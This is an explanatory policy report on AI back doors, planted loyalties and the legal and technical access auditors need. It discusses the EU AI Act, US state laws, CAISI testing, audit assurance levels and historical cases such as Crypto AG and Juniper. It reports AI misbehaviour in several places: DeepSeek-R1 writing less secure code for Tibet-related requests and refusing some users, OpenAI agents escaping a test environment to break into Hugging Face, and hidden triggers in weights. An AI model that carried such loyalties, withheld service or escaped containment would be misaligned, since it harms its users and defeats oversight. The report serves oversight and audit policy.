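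Tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 suggest that this worry isn't purely theoretical. In November 2025 CrowdStrike, a US security company, reported that the model wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the request had no political content, and in 27.2 per cent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused the difference.

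The model also refused about 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some cases it refused after planning a full answer in its reasoning. A self-hosted copy can therefore refuse to serve particular users without any signal from its maker.

CrowdStrike thought the insecure code for disfavoured groups was more likely a side effect than something DeepSeek had trained the model to write. On this explanation, training to follow Chinese political rules had taught the model to associate certain words with bad behaviour. Programmers in Tibet would get worse code either way. The result is easier to check than most claims about hidden access, because an auditor can give the same model the same task with and without the political detail. By a standard calculation, about 400 answers to each version are enough to detect a gap this large, but the auditor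 first has to think of testing prompts that mention Tibet.

### What public weights add

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders run such tests without permission. Check Point didn't need Alibaba's help to replay the command Cohere had recorded, and its result made a deliberate back door look less likely. If the model had been available only through Alibaba's servers, Alibaba could have changed it before anyone checked. A customer who keeps a downloaded copy also has much of what escrow offers, without needing an escrow agent or risking a dispute over release.

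However, a widely used model may have few auditors. People had downloaded Qwen3.8-Flash-Next more than three million times by the day after Cohere's post, according to Cornelißen, but most of them presumably wanted to use it rather than search it for triggers. Le Recul counts more than 113,000 models derived from the Qwen family, and nobody can vouch for what all of their makers have added. A customer should therefore compare the hash of the downloaded file with the hash of the file an auditor examined.

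Public weights don't guarantee future versions either. A developer can't recall copies people already have, but it can keep its next model closed. Customers who built their systems around the old model then have to choose between keeping an ageing model they control and switching to a newer one they can reach only through the developer's servers.

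## What access can outside authorities demand today?

Anyone can examine a model whose weights are public. To examine a closed model, an outside authority needs either the developer's permission or a legal right to inspect it. European regulators have such a right on paper. Three American states require developers to publish or report certain information, and one of them will soon require audits. US federal agencies test many leading models before release, but only because the developers have agreed.

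| Regime | Starts | What outsiders get | Legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | Documents, then access to the model if those are not enough | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 for most stand-alone systems | Documents and training data, then source code as a last resort | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes |
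| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Yes |
| US federal testing agreements | August 2024 | Government tests before and after release | No |
| US federal framework for frontier models | August 2026 | Up to 30 days' early access for the government | Formally no |

### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

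The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and high-risk systems, which are AI products for sensitive tasks like screening job applicants or assessing credit. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models.

The European Commission would start an inspection by using Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, which lets it require a developer to hand over technical documentation, including a description of where the training data came from, and to answer further questions. If this information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and request access through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to send requests to a model, or through other technical means, including source code. If a developer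 refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Source code alone would be of little use to an auditor, because a trigger or a loyalty is in the weights. The Commission's draft procedural rules were more specific. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, access could include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and modify. With this access, an auditor could run trigger scanners, try to remove a suspected back door and check which version customers were using. The Commission has since adopted the final rules as Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Their first recital repeats the Act's phrase about APIs and "further appropriate technical means", which is broad enough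 to cover weights, though a developer might contest that.

It is less clear whether the AI Office could use these powers to look for a developer's own back door, because the Act gives it no general mandate to do so. The office would have to argue that hidden access made the developer's documentation false or created a systemic risk, which the Act describes in terms of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A secret loyalty in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would be a strong candidate for systemic risk, but a trigger meant to sabotage one ministry's coding assistant might be too narrow. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European defence ministry in the Pentagon's position would have to rely on its contract.

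### Europe's powers over high-risk systems

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale meet EU rules, have different powers over high-risk systems. According to the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, Article 74 gives them "full access" to the documentation and to the developer's training, validation and testing data. Access to the training data could be very useful, because Lamerton and Roger found planted loyalties more easily there than in a model's answers.

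Source code is harder to get. Article 74 sets two conditions, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and checks based on the developer's own data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The article also mentions only source code, whereas Annex VII lets the certification bodies that assess some high-risk systems see the trained model and its parameters. A developer could therefore argue that Article 74 doesn't cover the weights.

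Article 74 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the requirements that an authority would be checking. Stand-alone high-risk systems do not have to meet them until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists other deadlines in 2028. Until the requirements apply, an authority would struggle to show that it needs source code to check compliance with them.

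Even after 2027, the requirement closest to hidden access is Article 15, which requires developers to protect high-risk systems against unauthorised third parties who try to alter them, for instance by poisoning the training data. That wording doesn't fit a back door planted by the developer itself. An inspector would have a better chance of punishing the developer for misleading the authority, which carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover.

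Many high-risk systems will also run on somebody else's model. A firm that sells recruitment software built on Claude can hand over its own code and fine-tuning data, but it doesn't have Anthropic's code or training data. The national authority would then need help from the AI Office. According to Orrick, the Omnibus expanded that office's enforcement role.

### Reports and audits in three American states

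California's SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that develop frontier models, the most capable ones, and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law gives no official a right to examine a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue.

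The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by its own staff, though the company's leadership could authorise such a change.

Incident reporting requirements also cover fewer events than the name suggests. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the law defines critical incidents in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A back door that subtly biased a chatbot's advice would be even less likely to qualify.

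New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires faster reporting. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that developers above the same revenue threshold will have 72 hours to report an incident and can face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. How much auditors could learn about hidden access depends on what they have to check. An auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own published framework can pass a company whose framework never mentions back doors.

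### Federal testing by agreement

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which it has since renegotiated, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Staff from across government can take part, and some testing can be classified.

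Few outside bodies have had comparable access, but CAISI mostly uses it to measure what models can do. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which makes sense for testing whether a model can help build a weapon. But customers don't use those versions, so a clean result on one would need a further check before it supported any claim about the released product.

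The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to assess adversaries' AI systems for "backdoors and other malicious behavior". That instruction does not call for an equivalent search of systems built by the American developers who signed the agreements.

The public may also learn less from these tests than it used to. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that the government had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

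### The unpublished framework

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a second arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are powerful enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director both sets that standard and applies it. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or permit. It sets no penalty for developers who decline, and it doesn't mention a search for hidden access.

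Companies may not be able to refuse in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

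The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the sequence of events supports its main point fairly well, because OpenAI had no statutory duty to hold back GPT-5.6 and had just seen what could happen to a competitor. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) likewise argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

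The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August but has not published it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the group's lawsuit to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in early November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

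If the framework did stop such sharing, an ally that wanted to check an American model before buying it might need the US government's consent as well as the developer's. As long as the framework's text stays secret, customers can't treat government approval as evidence about back doors, because they don't know whether anyone checked for them.

### Trade agreements and source code

Some trade agreements limit what a government can demand from foreign software companies. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement bars each country from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software from another member. For example, Canada could not make every American AI company deposit its source code before selling there.

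The article makes an exception for regulators and courts that need the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided they protect it from disclosure. The exception should cover an inquiry into a suspected back door. A standing rule that every new model must be inspected is less clearly covered, although a government could argue that each inspection is a specific one.

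Other agreements set different limits. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, protects only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The trade agreement between the EU and Britain preserves the powers of courts, competition authorities and regulators who protect the public's safety online. It also lets companies grant access under a contract, so a government buyer can often negotiate for access that a regulator could not require.

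All these clauses refer to source code, and it is debatable whether they cover weights. A government could argue that weights are numbers produced by a training program, not code, while a developer could reply that weights determine how a model behaves, as code does in ordinary software. The clauses protect only companies from other member countries, so they don't restrict what California can ask of OpenAI.

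### How much assurance an audit can give

A right of access is only as useful as the audit that follows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What it involves | Could it support a claim of no hidden access? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice: auditors rely heavily on the company's information and can speak mainly about one system | No |
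| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the company | Only narrower claims, such as that certain controls exist |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and broader coverage of systems and processes; not yet feasible | Stronger evidence, but the company could still deceive the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible | Possibly, if the audit looked for it |

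The third column is an inference from how Brundage and colleagues describe the levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Those levels are reasonable for checking an honest company's safety work, but a company with a secret back door is by definition deceiving its auditor, and only AAL-4 rules out such deception.

Even an AAL-4 audit would need a scope that includes planted loyalties. The proposal covers intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and broader social effects. A loyalty that the developer planted is intended behaviour, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. The simplest way to include it would be to make the company state in writing that it has no hidden access, because auditors under the proposal also verify the company's claims. Auditors would still face the technical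 limits on finding a trigger in the weights, and an employee could have planted one without the company knowing.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, as they would with an update.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Developers and auditors argue mostly about how much of a model's inner workings an auditor may see. Goyal and colleagues tested whether more queries or more computing power can make up for shallower access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how many of the model's internal layers each probe could read, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

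In the first audit, the probe estimated whether a model treated two groups differently. More queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access. In the second, the probe had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different input. Deeper access was decisive for this task, and access to the early layers helped most. In the third, the probe looked for lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. Access to one hidden layer made the main difference, and more queries and larger probes helped modestly. On kinds of lies that were not in the probe's training data, a larger probe helped, but deeper access did not always help.

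The second audit most closely resembles the case of a dishonest developer, and it is the one where an auditor could least do without access. That is a reason to resist a company's offer of more queries in place of the weights.

However, the evidence is preliminary. The first two audits used small classifiers built for the experiment, and none of the three involved a hidden trigger. "Computing power" meant the size of the probe, which never exceeded 200,000 parameters and would need very little computation to run, whereas replaying part of a training run takes vastly more. The probes also learned from labelled examples, which an auditor of a suspect commercial model would lack. Goyal and colleagues offer their method as a template for other audits, and testing it with planted triggers would be an obvious next experiment.

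### Theft, trade secrets and cost

Developers have serious reasons to limit access, above all the risk of theft. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) warn in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that remote evaluations expose models to theft and tampering, including by states. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary API access to extract training data and to train cheaper copies of a model.

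The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, also objects that repeating a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computing power and may reveal sensitive intellectual property. It argues that few organisations can do this work securely, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Auditors are indeed scarce, but partly because they have had so little access to systems on which to train. The cost depends on the check. Any leading developer could afford an exercise like the UK institute's sandbagging game, but replaying most of a training run would be a major expense.

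Several designs reduce the risk of theft:

- The auditor works at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines, under a non-disclosure agreement. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this format but considered it unfeasible in 2025.
- The auditor sends in programs that run on the full model, and receives results but never a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access.
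- The model and the auditor's tests meet inside a trusted execution environment, as in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype.
- Only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues suggest this, and also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share.

The last idea has an awkward consequence in this setting, since the model that writes the summary might be the one under suspicion.

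Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers who test their defences. Secrecy therefore justifies controlling how auditors work much better than it justifies keeping them out.

OpenAI set the terms of access for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An inquiry into hidden access could not work under those terms, because the developer would know in advance where investigators would look.

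### Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI's terms were not unusual. Brundage and colleagues write that most deep access comes through private contracts, which let the developer influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor publishes. An auditor who depends on the developer for the next contract also has a reason to be lenient. The engineers who caught Volkswagen did not have this problem, since a non-governmental organisation had hired them.

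Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. One option is a fund that all large developers pay into and a regulator uses to hire auditors. Developers would no longer choose their auditors, but the regulator would have more power.

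They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of companies listed in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. To test whether audit firms can find hidden access, it could run blind auditing games like the UK institute's, using models with and without planted back doors. If a firm missed most of the back doors, its audits would offer little reassurance.

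### Employees who know

An employee who helped plant a back door, or noticed one, could quickly tell an investigator about it, even if a scanner might never find it. Legal protection for such employees may therefore be the cheapest form of access.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. This might protect someone who reports a hidden loyalty in a model that could help someone seize power by force, but probably not someone who reports one that steers customers towards the company's other products. SB 53 also doesn't protect reports to private evaluators.

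That omission took on practical importance in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

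The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

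The public record does not show who is right, and neither side has suggested that the dispute involved a back door. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator should know. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had itself called in June for mandatory testing by CAISI, independent audits and whistleblower protections.

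Whatever happened at OpenAI, an employee at another company who finds something suspicious in a training set now has reason to wonder whether telling an evaluator is part of the job or a breach of trust. A law or an audit contract could remove that doubt by specifying which evaluators staff may speak to and what information they may share, and by barring the company from punishing them for it.

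## How does trusting a company differ from trusting a state regulator?

Once an inspector can read a developer's weights and records, the public has to trust the inspector as well as the developer. Governments hold most of the legal powers to demand such access, and a government may want hidden access of its own. A company and a state can both abuse that trust, but they differ in what they can do to people, who can stop them, and how easily people can get away from them.

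| | Company | State regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Motive for hidden access | Profit, convenience or its leaders' own views | Intelligence, law enforcement or political advantage |
| Power to compel | Can change or withdraw its product | Can fine, license, prosecute and demand records |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements | Classification, which may keep out legislators too |
| Legal limits | Contract, consumer and criminal law | Constitutional and administrative law, often with exceptions for national security |
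| Accountability | Owners, customers and courts | Voters, legislators and courts |
| Ability to leave | Customers can switch, at a cost | Most citizens can't, and foreign firms have to give up the market |

One argument for trusting a state regulator over a company is that the regulator has a duty to protect people who never chose the product. Someone who gets bad advice from a council's chatbot, for example, didn't sign the supplier's contract and can't cancel it. A regulator can also insist on answers, as American officials did with Volkswagen. Courts can overrule the state, as Judge Lin did when she vacated one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic.

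A company has less power over people than a state does, because it can't arrest its customers and most of them can switch to a competitor. A large AI developer would probably lose far more from a proven back door than it could earn by using one. Its competitors would want to publicise the discovery, and its customers could sue. A government caught running an illegal surveillance programme may lose an election, but the state keeps its police and its power to tax.

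Customers can punish a company only for what they find out, and a regulator's powers are much less useful when the suspect is another part of the same government. The Swiss company Crypto AG took advantage of both weaknesses for decades.

### Crypto AG

After the Second World War, Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments and armies around the world. Around 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, bought the company and hid their ownership behind a foundation registered in Liechtenstein. According to Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA*, the company reportedly had one secure line of products and another that the two agencies could break. The agencies targeted more than 100 countries.

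Reputation did little to stop this. *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) points out that the company was already well known to have put back doors into its equipment for the Americans, and that the documents that emerged in 2020 mainly added detail. The spying allegedly continued until at least 2018.

Switching to a competitor might not have protected Crypto AG's customers either. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the findings of a Swiss parliamentary committee, describes a second Swiss manufacturer, identified by the broadcaster SRF as Omnisec, that sold insecure devices to the federal government and two large corporations. Swiss law also offered foreign customers little protection. The committee concluded that Swiss intelligence could legally work with a foreign agency and use a Swiss company to spy on other countries.

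The Swiss state was no better at policing the company. Its foreign intelligence service learned in the autumn of 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak devices. The service collected technical details so that it could read the buyers' messages too, and did not warn them. Only its head and at most two other employees knew. Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned it, and no defence minister learned the truth until 2019.

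The committee believed that Crypto AG had never sold weak devices to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect what they bought and even influence its design. That finding favours inspection, but inspection didn't keep Omnisec's weak devices out of federal offices, though officials did eventually discover the problem. Foreign buyers gained nothing from these inspections, since an inspector who finds a weakness can fix its own equipment and go on exploiting everyone else's.

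### China's security evaluation centre

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), which reviews software for government use, is also a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian spy agency. Chinese state documents from 2009 to 2013 list the centre's director as head of the MSS bureau. Kozy (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, noted that Microsoft gave the centre its source code in 2003 under a security agreement. He thought the centre had likely been picking out flaws valuable for espionage since then.

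A cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 strengthened the centre's position. According to Recorded Future's *China’s Cybersecurity Law Gives the Ministry of State Security Unprecedented New Powers*, the centre can carry out national security reviews of technology that foreign companies want to sell in China, and can request source code as part of them. Few large companies could freely refuse, because refusing means giving up the Chinese information technology market, which forecasters then expected to reach $242 billion in 2018.

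There is strong evidence that the centre belongs to the MSS, but only circumstantial evidence that it has exploited flaws found in foreign companies' code. Recorded Future, a security company, describes such exploitation only as a possibility. Kozy's best clue is that the centre seemed to delay some reports in its public database of software flaws, and that hackers working for the MSS used one flaw a month before it became public. The hackers could have learned of that flaw without a code review.

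American agencies have kept flaws to themselves too. Recorded Future acknowledges that the NSA did not tell Microsoft about the flaws behind some of the NSA's hacking tools before another group obtained the tools. The difference is that the NSA doesn't run the US government's public database of flaws. Britain's Huawei centre had a milder version of the same conflict of interest. The agency overseeing it is part of GCHQ, which intercepts communications, but an oversight board published annual reports on the centre's work.

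This kind of inspector would have a similar opportunity with an AI model. With the weights, the inspector could search in private for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards and save them to use against other people who run the model.

### Ron Harris and the slot machines

An honest agency can still have a dishonest employee. In the early 1990s, Ron Harris was a computer programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, whose agents used laptops to check that slot machines worked correctly. The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* explains that Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops. Agents who connected the laptops to slot machines unknowingly installed a back door that paid a jackpot when triggered by a particular sequence of coins.

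Harris's second scheme required him only to read source code, not tamper with it. By late 1994 he could predict the results of some electronic games, and he and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in less than five minutes. The following month McNeal won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City, but the authorities arrested him before the casino paid. An Associated Press story cited in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’* attributes that win to highly confidential source code.

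A judge sentenced Harris to seven years in prison. The Las Vegas Sun's *Ex Control Board lab boss open up file of Del Papa* reports that Rex Carlson, who managed the regulator's own games laboratory, later got credit for uncovering the slot cheating. So the state dealt fairly well with a rogue employee once it noticed him, as a company with good internal controls might. The Swiss state had much more trouble, because the people keeping the secret ran its intelligence service.

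### The Clipper chip and Juniper's routers

Governments sometimes ask for access openly. In 1993 the NSA introduced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt people's communications but let the US government decrypt them. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) explains that the system encrypted a copy of each message's key under another key known to the government. Two agencies were each to hold half of the information needed to unlock a chip, but both belonged to the executive branch.

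Because the Clipper proposal was public, outsiders could find its faults. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption but lock the government out by forging the data that gave it access. The chip was never widely adopted. People who objected to Clipper could argue against it and decline to buy it, which Crypto AG's customers could not do.

Checkoway and colleagues also investigated what can happen when a product already contains something like government access. Juniper Networks sold routers whose operating system, ScreenOS, encrypted traffic. From 2008, ScreenOS got the random numbers for its encryption keys from Dual EC, a generator that the NSA had designed and the standards agency NIST had approved.

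Dual EC has two fixed, public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step, it multiplies a secret number s by Q to produce its output, and by P to produce its next secret number. Anyone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can multiply the output, sQ, by d to get sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore everything the generator produces afterwards. Without d, nobody knows a practical way to do this. ScreenOS revealed all but two bytes of the value an attacker needed, which left 65,536 possibilities to try.

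Juniper chose its own value for Q, a constant in its routers' random number generator, and never explained how. Outsiders therefore don't know whether anyone had the matching d, a secret number that lets its holder predict the generator's output. In 2012 an intruder changed the Q in Juniper's source code, and presumably knew the d that matched the new one. Juniper's official releases contained the intruder's Q until December 2015. The new random numbers looked just like the old ones, so no test of the routers' output could have exposed the change.

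A government that persuades a company to build in secret access therefore can't be sure that others won't be able to use it. Juniper's intruder needed to change only a few constants, which attracted much less attention than writing a back door from scratch would have. An AI model trained to obey a secret signal from an intelligence agency would carry a similar risk, since an intruder who reached the training system could train the model to obey a different signal.

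The state's checks also failed. An accredited laboratory certified ScreenOS without noticing that a second generator, meant to disguise Dual EC's output, never ran. NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC in 2013, after The New York Times strongly implied that the NSA had designed it to be breakable. CAISI, the main federal tester of AI models, began at NIST.

Juniper's conduct shows why people want a state that can compel companies to disclose information. Its first fix restored its original value of Q, a constant in the Dual EC random number generator, instead of removing Dual EC. It then either failed or refused to give further details, despite a congressional hearing. Checkoway and colleagues could reverse-engineer the released software, but they thought the remaining answers might be in the company's code history, bug reports and internal emails. A court or regulator could have ordered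 Juniper to hand those over.

### The buyer, regulator and evaluator

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a paper from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the US executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that secretly favours a foreign state or the company that made it, but no such incentive to catch one that favours the executive. Yet the bodies best placed to look, such as CAISI, the NSA and agencies' own testers, all belong to the executive.

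The same branch has great influence over developers. The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them in 2025. Other parts of the executive control exports, bring antitrust cases and decide which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. *Conflict of interest* (Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman), another version of the FAI article, suggests that a company might bias its model without an official asking if it expected faster approval or a better chance at a contract.

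Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a powerful head of state could push for military AI that puts their commands first. People can still check this kind of ambition by refusing orders, which an AI system secretly loyal to the head of state would not do. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korean commanders who refused orders during the country's constitutional crisis in 2024.

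Recent news supports FAI's concern about independence. In November 2026 PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described officials at CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. These conditions would make it harder for the public to find out if anyone had interfered with a test, though none of this shows that anyone did.

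Well-meant proposals can have the same blind spot. Banerjee and Aarne list foreign states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorists as the main threats to a model's integrity, but not the government that buys it, though they mention "domestic capture" as a reason for independent checks on political bias. They also recommend that teams from US intelligence agencies test developers' security. Such teams would probably find real security flaws, but their agencies could use what they learn about breaking into a training system to plant something there.

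FAI's argument is weaker on whether officials have sought a secret loyalty, because it gives no example. Its main precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The pressure also became public, whereas a planted loyalty would be useful only while it stayed secret.

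FAI also exaggerates when it claims that every institution positioned to evaluate leading models is inside the executive branch. The European Commission has legal powers to evaluate them, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The Commission and the Illinois auditors would not be looking specifically for loyalty to a US president, but they would have no reason to overlook it.

Elections also offer some protection, because a new president would have strong reason to check AI models for loyalties to the previous one. But developers replace their models far more often than a new president takes office, so the suspect version may no longer exist by then unless someone has kept a copy in escrow.

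### Is access for checking also access for shaping?

FAI calls evaluation "dual-use", arguing that the access that lets a government verify a model also lets it shape the model. This conflates three different things.

| | What it allows | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to read | Finding weaknesses, then exploiting them or staying silent | Harris's keno wins | Controlled access and a second inspector |
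| Permission to change | Installing a back door | The program on Harris's laptops | Comparing hashes before and after inspection |
| Informal pressure | Getting the developer to change the model | The campaign to remove social media posts | Public records of contacts and an independent evaluator |

Permission to read doesn't let an evaluator alter the model that customers use. If CAISI tests a copy on its own machines, nothing it does to the copy affects the original. But CAISI could still misuse what it learns, as Harris did, or keep quiet about someone else's back door, as Swiss intelligence did.

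Permission to change a system is much more dangerous than permission to inspect it, and an evaluator rarely needs to change a live system. Testing whether retraining removes a back door requires changing the weights, but the evaluator can do that on a copy and then delete it. Harris's laptops show that a tool meant only for checking may also be able to alter what it checks.

An official can apply informal pressure without access to a company's systems, by calling the chief executive, who can order the change. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 shows that such requests can work, though that request concerned when to release a model, not what to put in it. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the government's new process for advanced models could influence how companies develop them.

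FAI supports its claim by citing a 2023 executive order, which it says showed that the government could compel access to models. The order required developers to report safety test results, which is less than giving the government access to their models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The claim is therefore wrong if it means that an evaluator can automatically change what it examines, but a narrower version is persuasive. An official who secretly asks a developer for a favour can't normally tell whether the developer has complied. If the official also controls the evaluator, its tests could confirm that the model now behaves as requested. That would make the official's pressure more effective, even though only the developer changes the model.

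Openly stated rules can have a similar effect. Another executive order requires AI systems in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. These aims are reasonable, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that judgements about neutrality easily become political. A developer that depends on passing the test has good reason to learn what the current administration considers neutral.

### NVIDIA between two governments

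Inspection is harder still when two rival states both have reasons for suspicion. In 2025 a US lawmaker proposed requiring AI chips to verify their location and restrict when they start up, to stop smuggling into China, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. China feared that such controls were already in chips from NVIDIA, which makes most of the leading AI chips, and that summer a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks. NVIDIA defended its chips' security, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

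NVIDIA's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips contain back doors or kill switches, and argues that building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It uses the Clipper chip as its historical example. Juniper would have been a better example, because an intruder actually took over the weakness in its network devices.

NVIDIA's post treats different controls as if they were the same. A location check that the law requires and the customer knows about isn't hidden access, and it doesn't by itself let anyone turn off the chip. Restrictions on starting up come closer to a kill switch. NVIDIA also had a commercial interest in reassuring both governments. Its denial may well be true, but the post offers no evidence that a customer could use to check it, and Crypto AG could have published the same denial.

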